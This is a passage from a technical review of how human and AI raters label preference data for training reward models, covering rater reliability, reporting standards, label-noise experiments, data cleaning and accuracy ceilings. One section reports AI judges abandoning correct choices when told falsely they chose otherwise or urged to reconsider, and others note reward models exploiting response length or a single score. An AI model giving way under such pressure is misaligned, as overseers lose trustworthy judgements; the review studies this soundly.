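- Anthropic found that the gaps between its models' scores had shrunk since an earlier experiment. It had changed how the models chose their words, but it also suspected that raters' expectations had risen after weeks with better models. This is the contextual effect that broadcasters know well.
- In HelpSteer3, raters from Scale AI most often called one response "better", while those from the translation company Translated, who handled most languages other than English, more often gave ratings that averaged out to a tie. The companies may have trained people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Neither explanation can be ruled out without pairs that both groups judged.
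- OpenAI revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project. It told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A fixed set of pairs would have shown how many choices each change reversed.

Session limits are just as hard to find. OpenAI says its contractors worked on the task full-time but doesn't say how long they worked without a break. PRISM's task took 70 minutes on average, more than twice BT.500's limit for a session, though participants may not have done it in one sitting. PRISM did instruct its models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce fatigue.

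*PrivacyAlign* (2026) comes closest to a strict limit. Its 599 raters judged how well AI assistants handled private information, and each could submit only one set of six items. They had to explain every choice in at least 12 words, which makes careless clicking slower. But six judgements are far too few to show whether a rater is reliable. *PrivacyAlign* relied instead on entry requirements, including a university degree and a 99% approval rate on Prolific, the site that supplied the raters.

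*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without some way to monitor raters, even well-intentioned people will drift towards random choices that save effort. It treats this as an incentive problem. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

### Who can see the individual ratings

PRISM is the only one of the five datasets from hired raters that definitely links every rating to an identifier and a profile of the rater. The profile includes age, education, religion and a short statement of values. *PRISM-X* (2026) reused the data to study models that adapt to individual users, and notes that few datasets have the features such work needs.

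Commercial developers disclose less than they used to. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found developers of major models had virtually stopped describing their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Competition probably explains much of this, since labelling instructions show what a company wants its model to do. Meta's account of Llama 2 describes its tests in detail but omits the number of raters.

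Privacy is a better reason to withhold data. PRISM's participants discussed abortion, religion and war, so a reader who recognised someone from their profile would learn what they had said about these subjects. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms, searched the text for personal details and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone. A developer that only wants to let others check its raters' reliability could leave the profiles out.

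Some developers have become more open. Nvidia originally published only average scores for HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3's predecessor, but later added the individual ratings. Zhang and colleagues needed those ratings to measure how often HelpSteer2's raters held opposite views.

Open data also lets researchers check whether results depend on who was asked. PRISM applied its own ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes and compared the resulting ranking with the one from its own participants. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with the Arena's visitors, while zephyr-7b, a small open model, did much better. PRISM's participants talked more about controversial subjects, and the Arena's visitors more about programming and other tasks. The difference may therefore come from the prompts as much as from the people, but in either case neither ranking applies to users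 in general.

### What a dataset paper should report

BT.500 requires a laboratory to publish its mean scores and confidence intervals, the average score over the whole experiment, and the results before and after any post-screening. The laboratory must also give details of the test configuration and materials, the type of picture source and display, the number and type of raters, and any reference systems. The standard defines a common file format so that laboratories can exchange their data.

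HelpSteer3 and PRISM satisfy most of this list. Both describe their prompts, models and raters in detail, and HelpSteer3 also includes its guidelines. HelpSteer3's equivalent of the overall average score is a mean preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so raters did not favour the first or second position overall. However, it lacks the comparison before and after filtering, which BT.500 would require and which the high kappa makes especially important.

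A reporting list for preference datasets can be short:

- **Raters.** How many there were, how the developer recruited and paid them, and what share of the labels came from the busiest 20.
- **Selection.** Each test, its pass mark, how many people failed, and who decided the correct answers.
- **Instructions.** The full text, with the date of every change.
- **Items.** Where the prompts came from, which models wrote the responses, and how the software chose their order on the screen.
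- **Judgements.** The number of labels per item, the scale, and what raters could do about a tie.
- **Working time.** Typical time per judgement and the longest session.
- **Checks.** How many items were repeated, fixed across batches or had known answers, and how raters did on them.
- **Agreement.** Who agreed with whom, on what question, before and after filtering.
- **Data.** Every individual rating, including those removed, with an arbitrary number for the rater and a date.

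Most of these take a sentence or two to report, and a developer that considers its prompts secret could still publish everything except the items and the data. The entry on the busiest raters comes from Anthropic's experience, which showed that a dataset with hundreds of contributors can still mostly reflect the tastes of 20 of them.

### Where AI judges have replaced raters

Many preference labels no longer come from people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists nine public datasets for general chatbots, released between 2022 and 2025. Two of them, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the rater, two combined data from people and AI, and five relied on people. The leading companies publish so little that their practices are much harder to determine, but in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists to label data.

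Nvidia gives several reasons for using human raters rather than an AI judge. GPT-4 tends to give higher ratings to its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms restrict some commercial uses of its output. Nvidia also knew of no evidence on how well an AI judge acting as a specialist compares with a real specialist. It allowed its raters to use a search engine but banned chatbots, because raters might otherwise have submitted GPT-4's ratings as their own.

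Other developers combine human and AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled a "gold" set of pairs, and AI judges then labelled many more. The judges received the same guidelines as the people, minus the passages on using AI and, for some models, those on web search. They also saw up to eight examples from the gold set. Each human label, right or wrong, can therefore influence many AI labels.

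Researchers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. *TaP* (2025) did this on 300 randomly chosen pairs. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. AI judges agreed with people up to 90.3% of the time and with one another more than 90% of the time.

People can agree more with an AI judge than with each other, as they did here, if the judge usually picks the majority's choice. If each person picks the majority's choice 89% of the time, two people will agree on 0.89² + 0.11², or 80%, of pairs. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with each of them 89% of the time. The result therefore suggests that the AI judge was good at predicting the typical answer, but it would be equally good at reproducing a mistake that most people make. Agreement among the AI judges is even weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data may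 share biases.

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, had four people judge each pair of responses, allowed ties, and showed the two responses in random order. This follows BT.500 more closely than most training datasets do. The extra care is needed because these labels are used to evaluate the judge. A few hundred pairs are enough only for a rough estimate. With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points, which is too wide to choose between two judges that differ by two or three points.

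## Does better labelling produce a better model?

A developer who asks three raters about each pair instead of one triples the labelling bill, and screening raters, training them and repeating items add to it. The extra spending is worthwhile only if it improves the trained model or makes measurements of its quality more accurate.

### Why random errors may not matter much

The case for cheap labels begins with arithmetic. Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability p, and misclicks then flip a random share e of the labels. The share of labels that favour A becomes

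p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

The lean towards A shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, but it stays on the right side of 50% as long as fewer than half the labels flip. With enough data, a reward model should still learn that A is better, only with less confidence. The number of labels needed to detect a lean grows with the inverse square of its size, so for close pairs the flips multiply it by about 1/(1 − 2e)²:

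| Labels flipped | Gap learned when the true gap is 1 | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 25 |

The last column helps in deciding how much to pay for accuracy. A protocol that cuts errors from 30% to 20% makes each label worth 2.25 times as much, so it is worth using if it raises the cost per label by a smaller factor. A majority vote of three is poor value by this measure. If single labels are wrong 25% of the time, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time, so its result is worth 1.9 times as much as a single label but costs three times as much.

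In experiments, reward models have generally tolerated randomly flipped labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' tolerance, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept 79% of it. The flips mostly pulled the models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5, as the arithmetic implies.

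In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random, and to 53.2% when all were. A random label is right about half the time, so randomizing half the labels is roughly like flipping a quarter of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels were wrong. The results still followed the scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that more data is needed to average out the noise.

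The language model itself also performs well until label errors become very common. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, used them to label a smaller model's answers, corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the smaller model on the result. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate against the untrained model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong.

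Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' labels are wrong. The benefit of better labelling therefore depends on a dataset's initial error rate. There is little to gain at 19%, but at 37% a few more careless raters could do real damage.

### Raters who missed swapped choices

These experiments mostly assume that errors are random and that raters have a stable preference to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) challenges both assumptions. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices in writing. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

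Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps. One of Wu's raters chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to Venus, but after the swap praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet.

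In 42 of the 200 explanations raters gave after a swap they didn't report, they defended the content of the response they had rejected. In 69, they described the response they had actually chosen, perhaps because they wrote from memory or noticed the swap and said nothing. Another 71 were too vague to match to either response.

The study shows that written explanations are a poor safeguard against recording errors. Such errors do happen. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that nobody found until months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The study does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary labelling software records the choice before anyone explains it, and the recorded choices here were what the raters had picked. The explanation page also displayed only one response, so raters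 might catch more swaps in a tool that shows both.

AI judges had a different weakness, which was giving way when urged to reconsider. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some relied on their own written reasons to catch the mistake. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted the false claim in 1.5% of trials when it had given reasons and in 51.7% when it had given only its choice. When Wu stated the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave way in 91.4% of trials.

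### Accuracy barely fell, but the margin halved

Wu next flipped labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The margin is the average amount by which a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping about 33% halved the larger model's. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss this damage, because the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

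Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flipping 20% of labels halves the learned gap when the true gap is 2. This smaller margin is not harmful in itself, because halving every score would leave every ranking unchanged, and a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

With 10% of labels flipped, however, the smaller model reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy hardly moved because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels caused only part of this change. Some of the change was systematic, since the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. The reward model relied more on length as the labels became less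 informative.

A result from video generation suggests that a reward model's margin can affect the generator trained with it, even when accuracy does not change. When Lian and colleagues added a penalty to the training of their reward model, its accuracy stayed at about 78%, but its margin fell from 3.72 to 2.97. The generator trained with it scored 0.883 instead of 0.900 on the automatic test of how realistic people look. The penalty also pushed the reward model towards simple pass-or-fail classification, so the smaller margin may not have caused the lower score.

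The effect of label errors depended heavily on which pairs were mislabelled. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random (44%). Flipping the 30% with the largest margins reversed only 23%. This is surprising, because a wrong label has a larger gradient on a clear pair than on a close one. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) supports this. With a fixed number of simulated labels, labelling pairs that the reward model scored close together gave better results. However, human raters also make the most mistakes on close pairs.

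However, Wu's test introduced more error than ordinary indecision would. A rater who cannot choose will pick the worse response about half the time, but Wu reversed every one of the closest pairs, which is more like a bias that all raters share when the choice is hard. Gao and colleagues simulated the milder case, in which errors were more likely on close pairs but the labels were still right more often than wrong. They found no significant difference from purely random errors at the same rate. Shared errors on close pairs are therefore the main concern.

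In a last experiment, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on unflipped labels scored all the picks. That model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than random ones. The picks of the model trained with half the labels flipped scored no higher than random ones, although the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

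This experiment's largest weakness is its judge, which was trained on the same dataset as the models it judged and, in the clean condition, graded its own picks. No people compared the chosen responses. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) did use human listeners to test synthetic speech. They trained speech models to maximise a single automatic quality score. The score rose while listeners rated the speech worse, and an equal mix of several scores resisted the problem. Those scores were flawed for reasons other than flipped labels, but training on one of them produced the same false sign of progress.

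Wu acknowledges other limits. Commercial reward models often have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more, and the larger of the two tested models tolerated twice as many flips. All the training used one dataset, and no language model went through full reinforcement learning.

The dataset also contained errors before any flipping. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. That estimate looks too low, because if both groups make random errors equally often, 63% agreement implies that each is wrong about 25% of the time. The smaller model's margin would then have halved when about 33% of all labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 41% were, so the models were more robust to label errors than the headline figures suggest.

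### Training on cleaned or better labels

Adding errors to labels shows how much noise harms a model, but not whether a developer can remove the noise already there. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained Meta's Llama3-8B on four preference datasets, both uncleaned and after cleaning with each of 13 automatic methods. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers.

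Only one method raised the score on all four datasets. Six public reward models voted on each pair, and Yeh and Li removed the pair if a majority disagreed with its label:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed by majority vote | Same pairs flipped instead | Methods that beat no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8 of 13 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3 of 13 |
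| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6 of 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5 of 13 |

Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Flipping suspect labels was usually worse than removing the pairs. Yeh and Li read a sample of the suspect pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, so there was no right label to restore. Part of the benefit of cleaning therefore came from removing poor prompts rather than from making the labels more accurate.

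*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found the opposite about flipping. It estimated the strength of each preference and found that the weakest 20% of the data harmed the reward model. Flipping the labels it identified as incorrect improved accuracy. Flipping probably helps only when the method for finding mistakes is accurate.

In Yeh and Li's experiment, reward models both cleaned the data and scored the results, so training on the cleaned data may partly have taught models to produce answers that reward models score highly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also rated the answers from models trained on majority-vote-cleaned data as better or equal in 65% to 77% of cases. But ties counted as successes, so a model that had not improved could score well above 50%. People checked only 50 comparisons, all from one dataset.

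The closest thing to a test of human labelling practices comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before their labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
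| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of one another. The first gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the last gain of 3.2 is hard to explain by chance. A search engine corrects factual mistakes that many raters share, while extra labels from the same raters would repeat them. However, the AI assistants may have contributed to the better judgement, and annotators probably spent longer on each pair under the full protocol.

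More data did not make up for a lack of checking. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over its starting level. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Most of the uncurated pairs had not been labelled by people, so this comparison provides little evidence about careless human raters.

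None of these studies spent the same sum on raw labels and on repeated or better-screened ones, trained a model on each set, and had a blind panel compare the results. The error arithmetic suggests that collecting more pairs would produce the better model if the labelling mistakes are random, and that improving the protocol would if raters share the same mistakes, but nobody has confirmed this with a trained model.

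### The ceiling that noisy test labels set

If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model will score only 80%. More generally, for a model with true accuracy a,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 74% and one that is right 85% of the time would score 71%, so a real difference of five points shrinks to three. This also helps to explain why accuracy moved so little in Wu's experiment. If about 25% of the test labels there were wrong as well, every measured fall was half the true one, and the true fall behind the measured 4.5 points was about 9 points.

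A developer can reverse the calculation to estimate accuracy from agreement rates. In *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates AI travel plans, annotators chose among three verdicts, and pairs of them agreed 71.7% of the time. If their errors are random and independent, each annotator matched the true verdict 83.9% of the time. The automatic evaluator agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time, which under the same assumptions means it matched the true verdict 68.9% of the time. These assumptions also imply that all three annotators would agree at a rate close to the observed 59.0%.

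Pieper and Voran's limit for predictors of ratings is simpler to state in terms of reliability, the share of the variance in a panel's average scores that comes from real differences in quality. Rating errors average out to zero at every level of quality, so the covariance between the true scores and the panel's averages equals the variance of the true scores. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

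highest expected correlation = √reliability

If reliability is 0.81, no predictor can be expected to correlate above 0.9 with the panel's averages. This ceiling ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the 18 tests that Pieper and Voran examined. A predictor can exceed it by chance on one test, but not consistently. The ceiling does not apply to training data, because a model can memorise the errors in that data.

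With few ratings, the ceiling can be very low. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) asked people how safe street images looked. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so the best expected correlation with single ratings would be 0.37. Averaging the study's several ratings per image raised the ceiling to 0.74, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a ceiling of 0.91 with 30 ratings. The study's predictor reached 0.26, so noisy ratings explain only part of its weak result.

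Some published ceilings are less dependable. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers compared AI-generated graphics. The paper uses the average share of designers who chose the winner, 74.1%, to estimate how well one person predicts the panel. But each designer's own vote helps decide the winner, so five people clicking at random would score 69% by the same formula.

Asonitis and colleagues use a similar ceiling for speech, which is the share of listeners who side with the majority on pairs with a clear winner. This share was 88.7% for older synthetic speech with audible flaws, but one automatic score matched listeners' preferences 90.9% of the time. A predictor can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling only measures how well a single listener predicts the majority.

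For four modern commercial speech systems, the same kind of ceiling was 76.4%, while the best automatic score reached 52.8% and choosing the longer clip reached 52.4%. But when Asonitis and colleagues split the 15 listeners for each pair into random halves, the two majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Even a predictor that knew which clip the whole population preferred would match a half-panel's majority at most 62% of the time. A better metric therefore could not close most of the gap between 52.8% and 76.4%.
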